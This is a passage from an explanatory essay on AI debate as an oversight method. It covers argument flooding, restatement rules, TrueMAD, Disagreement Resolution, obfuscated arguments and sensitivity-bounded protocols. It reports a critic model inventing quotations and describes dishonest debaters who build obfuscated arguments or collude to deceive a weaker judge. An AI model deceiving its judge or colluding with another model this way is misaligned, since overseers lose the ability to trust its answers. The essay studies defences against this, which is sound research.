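The concession rule keeps a debater from ignoring a strong argument in the hope that the judge forgets it. But a debater can abuse the rule by making more arguments than the opponent has room to answer. Suppose each speech has a limit of 150 words. Alice makes ten weak arguments in 15 words each, and Bob needs 30 words to rebut each one. He can answer only five, so he "concedes" the other five, and Alice wins on arguments that nobody has examined.

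This only works if Alice's arguments are separate reasons for her conclusion. If she needs all ten to be true, Bob can defeat her by refuting any one of them, so each extra claim gives him another chance to win. Irving and colleagues' rule that one successful refutation is enough suits arguments that depend on every claim, while the concession rule suits separate reasons.

The concession rule is also too strong, because it sets the chance of a flaw in an unanswered argument to zero. Even if the silent debater would have exposed 80% of flaws (*d* = 0.8), silence lowers a 50% chance of a flaw only to 17%. If Bob has room to answer only half of Alice's arguments and picks them at random, *d* is effectively 0.4, and the chance falls only to about 38%.

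There are several ways to limit the damage:

- **Cap the number of claims.** Barnes and colleagues allow two to four per round, within 250 characters.
- **Weigh what was dropped.** An unanswered remark that the bridge looks sturdy should count for no more than it would have if Bob had agreed with it.
- **Allow group answers.** If five arguments rely on the same bad source, one objection to the source should answer all five.

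Tight word limits on critics seem to have kept the judge reliable in one training experiment. But they would also make floods of arguments more effective unless the other side had a similar limit.

### Restating the opponent's case

Another rule would require Bob to restate Alice's argument to her satisfaction before he replies to it. He couldn't claim she thinks the bridge can carry any weight forever, because she would reject that restatement. Restating the argument might also reveal early that they mean different things by "safe".

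In a competitive debate, however, Alice has a reason to reject every restatement Bob offers. Each rejection uses up his time, and she could hold out for a version stronger than what she said, such as one claiming that her load test covered moving lorries. One solution is to give her a single chance to object. If she rejects Bob's restatement, she has to write her own in the same number of words, and he replies to that. Another model could check that her version adds nothing to her original speech.

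The evidence about requiring debaters to restate the other side's argument is indirect. In Younis's experiment, people rated a speaker who accurately summarised the other side only 0.04 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than one who gave no summary. If judges of AI debates react the same way, debaters won't learn to restate arguments fairly just by trying to win, so a rule would have to make them do it. Such a rule would probably have helped in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training experiments, where the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution it was criticising.

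Requiring debaters to restate an argument before answering it doesn't stop them from attacking a weak man. Bob can accurately restate Alice's argument that the bridge looks sturdy, refute it, and ignore the load test. To prevent this, the rule would have to make him restate the argument her case most depends on, and she should probably be the one to identify it.

### Making each model advise a particular peer

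In ordinary multi-agent debate, no model has to examine any particular answer. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents TrueMAD, a method in which the models share their answers and then each writes advice to each of the others. The advice can support the other model's reasoning, point out a mistake, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Each model then revises its answer, but it may ignore the advice.

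They tested this with four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each copy gave an initial answer and revised it four times. Average accuracy across the three sets was 3.62 percentage points higher than in ordinary multi-agent debate. The gain was largest in mathematics (5.56 points) and smallest on the misconception questions (1.42 points).

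Each of the four models advises the other three, so the method needs 12 extra model calls before each revision, which raises the total from 20 calls per question to 68. More computation might improve the answers by itself, so Bao and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of extra calls. In one, the models wrote general notes on the whole set of answers, and the researchers distributed the notes at random. In the other, each model criticised its own answer three times.

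They also tried a simpler alternative, in which they only instructed the models to evaluate the other answers and respond with support, counterarguments or questions.

| What models received before revising | Extra calls per revision | Average accuracy | Average rebuttal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others' answers | 0 | 53.9% | 3.6 |
| The same, with an instruction to evaluate them | 0 | 54.5% | 4.3 |
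| The same, with three general notes | 12 | 55.0% | – |
| The same, with three criticisms of their own answer | 12 | 54.4% | – |
| The same, with advice from each other model | 12 | 57.6% | 4.7 |

Extra computation therefore explains at most a modest part of the gain. TrueMAD was 2.57 points ahead of the control with general notes and 3.19 points ahead of the one with self-criticism. But the models generated new initial answers for each method, and each method was run only three times, so some of these differences could be luck.

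The last column, *rebuttal precision*, comes closer than most measures to rating responsiveness. Another language model reads the exchange and scores each revised answer from 1 to 10. To score high, an answer must address a specific argument, locate the exact error, explain why it is wrong and show what difference it makes. General agreement or disagreement scores low. Under TrueMAD, the averages ranged from 3.82 in mathematics to 5.42 on misconceptions.

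Those scores are still low, but the models weren't necessarily evasive. When all the answers are correct, there is no error to locate, so a correct answer may score badly. Also, the ratings cover the revised answers rather than the advice, where most of the criticism should appear.

The simple instruction to evaluate other answers produced almost two thirds of TrueMAD's improvement in rebuttal precision, but only about a sixth of its improvement in accuracy. So models can sound much more precise without reaching many more right answers, which is a reason to check the precision rating against something else before using it as a training target.

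Advice did seem to help models change their minds for good reasons. In ordinary debate on the mathematics problems, models abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. The ratio of the correction rate to the abandonment rate was 0.85, and it rose to 1.96 with advice.

All of this is joint problem-solving without a weaker judge, so it isn't oversight. An oversight debater would have a strong incentive to give its opponent bad advice. TrueMAD also solves a problem that two-sided debates mostly don't have, which is that nobody is responsible for answering a particular model. In a two-sided debate, Bob already knows whom he has to answer, but he may avoid the strongest part of his opponent's argument. TrueMAD doesn't prevent this, because it lets advisers choose which part to discuss.

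### Finding the crux and allowing models to switch sides

In Disagreement Resolution, the cooperative method that Jiang and colleagues tested, two models begin with different answers to a question. In each turn, both read the previous arguments and try to identify the crux of their disagreement, which may be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

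The method draws on *double crux*, a technique in which people who disagree look for a point that would change both their minds. It should prevent a lot of talking past each other, since a model that can change its answer gains little by defending a side issue.

Jiang and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start:

| Models giving advice | Stronger model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
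|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

On average, Disagreement Resolution did much better than debate and somewhat better than double consultancy. But all of its advantage over double consultancy came from the second pair. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge did better when it read two independent cases than when the models tried to resolve their disagreement.

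Debate was also a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have got 50% by guessing, and debate did no better. The debaters had not been trained to debate.

Always trusting the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution. A judge might not know which model is stronger, but the method could work mainly by letting that model win. To check, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still averaged about 59%, compared with 42% for debate. Trusting the same model every time would have scored about 50%, so the exchange itself seems to have helped. They didn't report double consultancy on these questions.

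#### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Whether its verdict was right therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer.

Debaters who come to agree often settle on a wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, verdicts based on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were right less than 40% of the time. The pair must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer in about three cases out of five, even though one of them had started with the right answer every time. When their disagreement disappears, the judge also loses a warning that something might be wrong.

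This may be why Disagreement Resolution helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge on each set of questions, but about 3 points worse for the two stronger judges. A strong judge can learn something from seeing the models disagree.

The method also relies on the models cooperating. Jiang and colleagues rightly say that debate is vulnerable to dishonest models too, but Disagreement Resolution depends more on honesty. A dishonest model in a debate faces an opponent that gains by exposing it, whereas in Disagreement Resolution its partner has been told to look for common ground and can be talked out of a correct answer. Two dishonest models could also deceive the judge by agreeing with each other.

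### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

Every rule so far relies on debaters being able to answer an argument when they have to. Barnes and Christiano found that they often can't. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both debaters know that a conclusion is false, but neither knows which step of the argument for it is wrong.

Such arguments are surprisingly easy to construct. Suppose the bridge is in fact safe, and Bob has to argue that it will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry. He picks something that neither debater knows, such as whether the river bed under the east pier is clay, and makes two claims:

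1. The river bed is clay.
2. If the river bed is clay, the bridge will collapse.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, if we count the second as false only when the river bed is clay and the bridge stands. If the bed is clay, the second claim is false because the bridge won't collapse, and if it isn't clay, the first is false. Alice knows the bridge is safe, so she knows Bob has made a mistake, but she can't say where.

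If she objects to either claim, Bob can support it with two more claims built the same way. After ten levels, his argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

Distrusting long arguments that nobody can fully check would also count against honest experts, who sometimes need them. A physicist with years of experience on similar problems may see at once that an answer is right, but need dozens of steps to prove it to someone without that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI. A calculation that is short in a form an AI system can follow may be too long for the system to write out in a form people can check.

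The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases, a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says contains a mistake somewhere. The steps the judge checks all turn out to be right if the argument is honest, and almost all do if it is obfuscated.

The concession rule makes this worse, because it treats an argument as correct if the opponent can't point to a flaw. An opponent who can examine only ten of 1,024 steps has about a 1% chance of finding the mistake (*d* ≈ 0.01), so the judge's mind should hardly change when the opponent doesn't find it.

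Cross-examination doesn't help either. Bob can answer every question consistently, and even honestly, because neither he nor Alice knows where the mistake is.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. They were less sure how much such arguments would help a dishonest debater in free-form debates, where there are already easier ways to cause confusion. They had no solution, and concluded that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

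### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a probability that it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Under these rules, the honest debater no longer has to locate the mistake.

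In the bridge example, Bob is the prover and Alice is the estimator. She can honestly say that each of his two claims has a 50% chance of being true. To win, Bob has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which he can't do reliably if he, like Alice, doesn't know what the river bed is made of. So Alice no longer loses for failing to find something that neither of them can find.

The method has trouble if Bob lists all 1,024 steps of his longer argument at once. Since one of them is false, the honest estimate that any given step is true is about 99.9%. The conclusion then depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100%, which no judge could detect. The guarantee therefore covers only claims that debaters can divide into parts so that small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion.

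*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes two other limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a debater could still win dishonestly on a few. It also ensures only that for each dishonest strategy, some strategy beats it. The winning strategy may depend on the dishonest one in a complicated way, which makes it harder to train a debater to find it.

#### The 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a simpler game for the same kind of claim. The defender breaks the claim into parts and says which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks one part by lottery, and the debate continues on that part until the question is small enough for a person to answer.

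Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the defender says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, since 50 would be a majority. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a misreported one, without knowing anything about the papers. If the defender says that only 50 do, a single false report could change the result. The critic would have to check all 50, so it can reject the argument as too sensitive.

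The general measure of sensitivity, called *fractional block sensitivity*, works as follows. Give each part *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>* of at least zero. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of parts *B* whose reversal would change the conclusion. The sensitivity *ρ* is the smallest total that satisfies this:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such set } B.$$

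With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. The critic picks part *i* with probability *t<sub>i</sub>*/*ρ*. If the conclusion is false, the parts the defender got wrong form one of the sets *B*, so their weights add up to at least 1. The critic therefore has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a wrong part.

| Argument | Sensitivity *ρ* | Guaranteed chance of picking a false part, if the conclusion is false |
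|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 2% |
| 1,024 steps listed in one round, all of them necessary | 1,024 | 0.1% |

The rules set a maximum sensitivity for each round. If the maximum is 4 and Bob lists all 1,024 steps of his argument about the bridge in one round, he loses immediately. But if he splits each claim into two, as before, every round has a sensitivity of 2 and passes. Alice then picks one of two claims at random at each of the ten levels, so a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Catching Bob 95% of the time would take about 3,000 debates. In both cases, Alice doesn't have to know where the mistake is, as she did under the concession rule.

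The guarantees are also stronger than the 2025 method's. They hold for each individual question, and playing honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Debates have to be repeated to catch false claims reliably. If an argument has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so catching it 95% of the time could take about 190 debates. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 final questions in an argument with three levels of 99 parts each. But the number of debates needed rises quickly with depth and sensitivity, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol of this general kind can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

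These rules also penalize some honest arguments. A long, correct proof in which every step is necessary either exceeds the limit or, if its author splits it into pairs, takes as many debates to check as Bob's argument about the river bed. To avoid this, the author would have to support the conclusion another way, for example with several independent lines of evidence, which may not be possible. This is a reasonable demand for research that relies on fuzzy judgments, because an argument that fails if one judgment in a thousand is wrong shouldn't convince anybody.

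These mathematical results about ideal debates assume that both sides agree on how the parts of an argument combine and that a person answers the last small question correctly. Real debaters would still have to produce suitable arguments, and a person can misjudge even a small question if it depends on a word like "safe".
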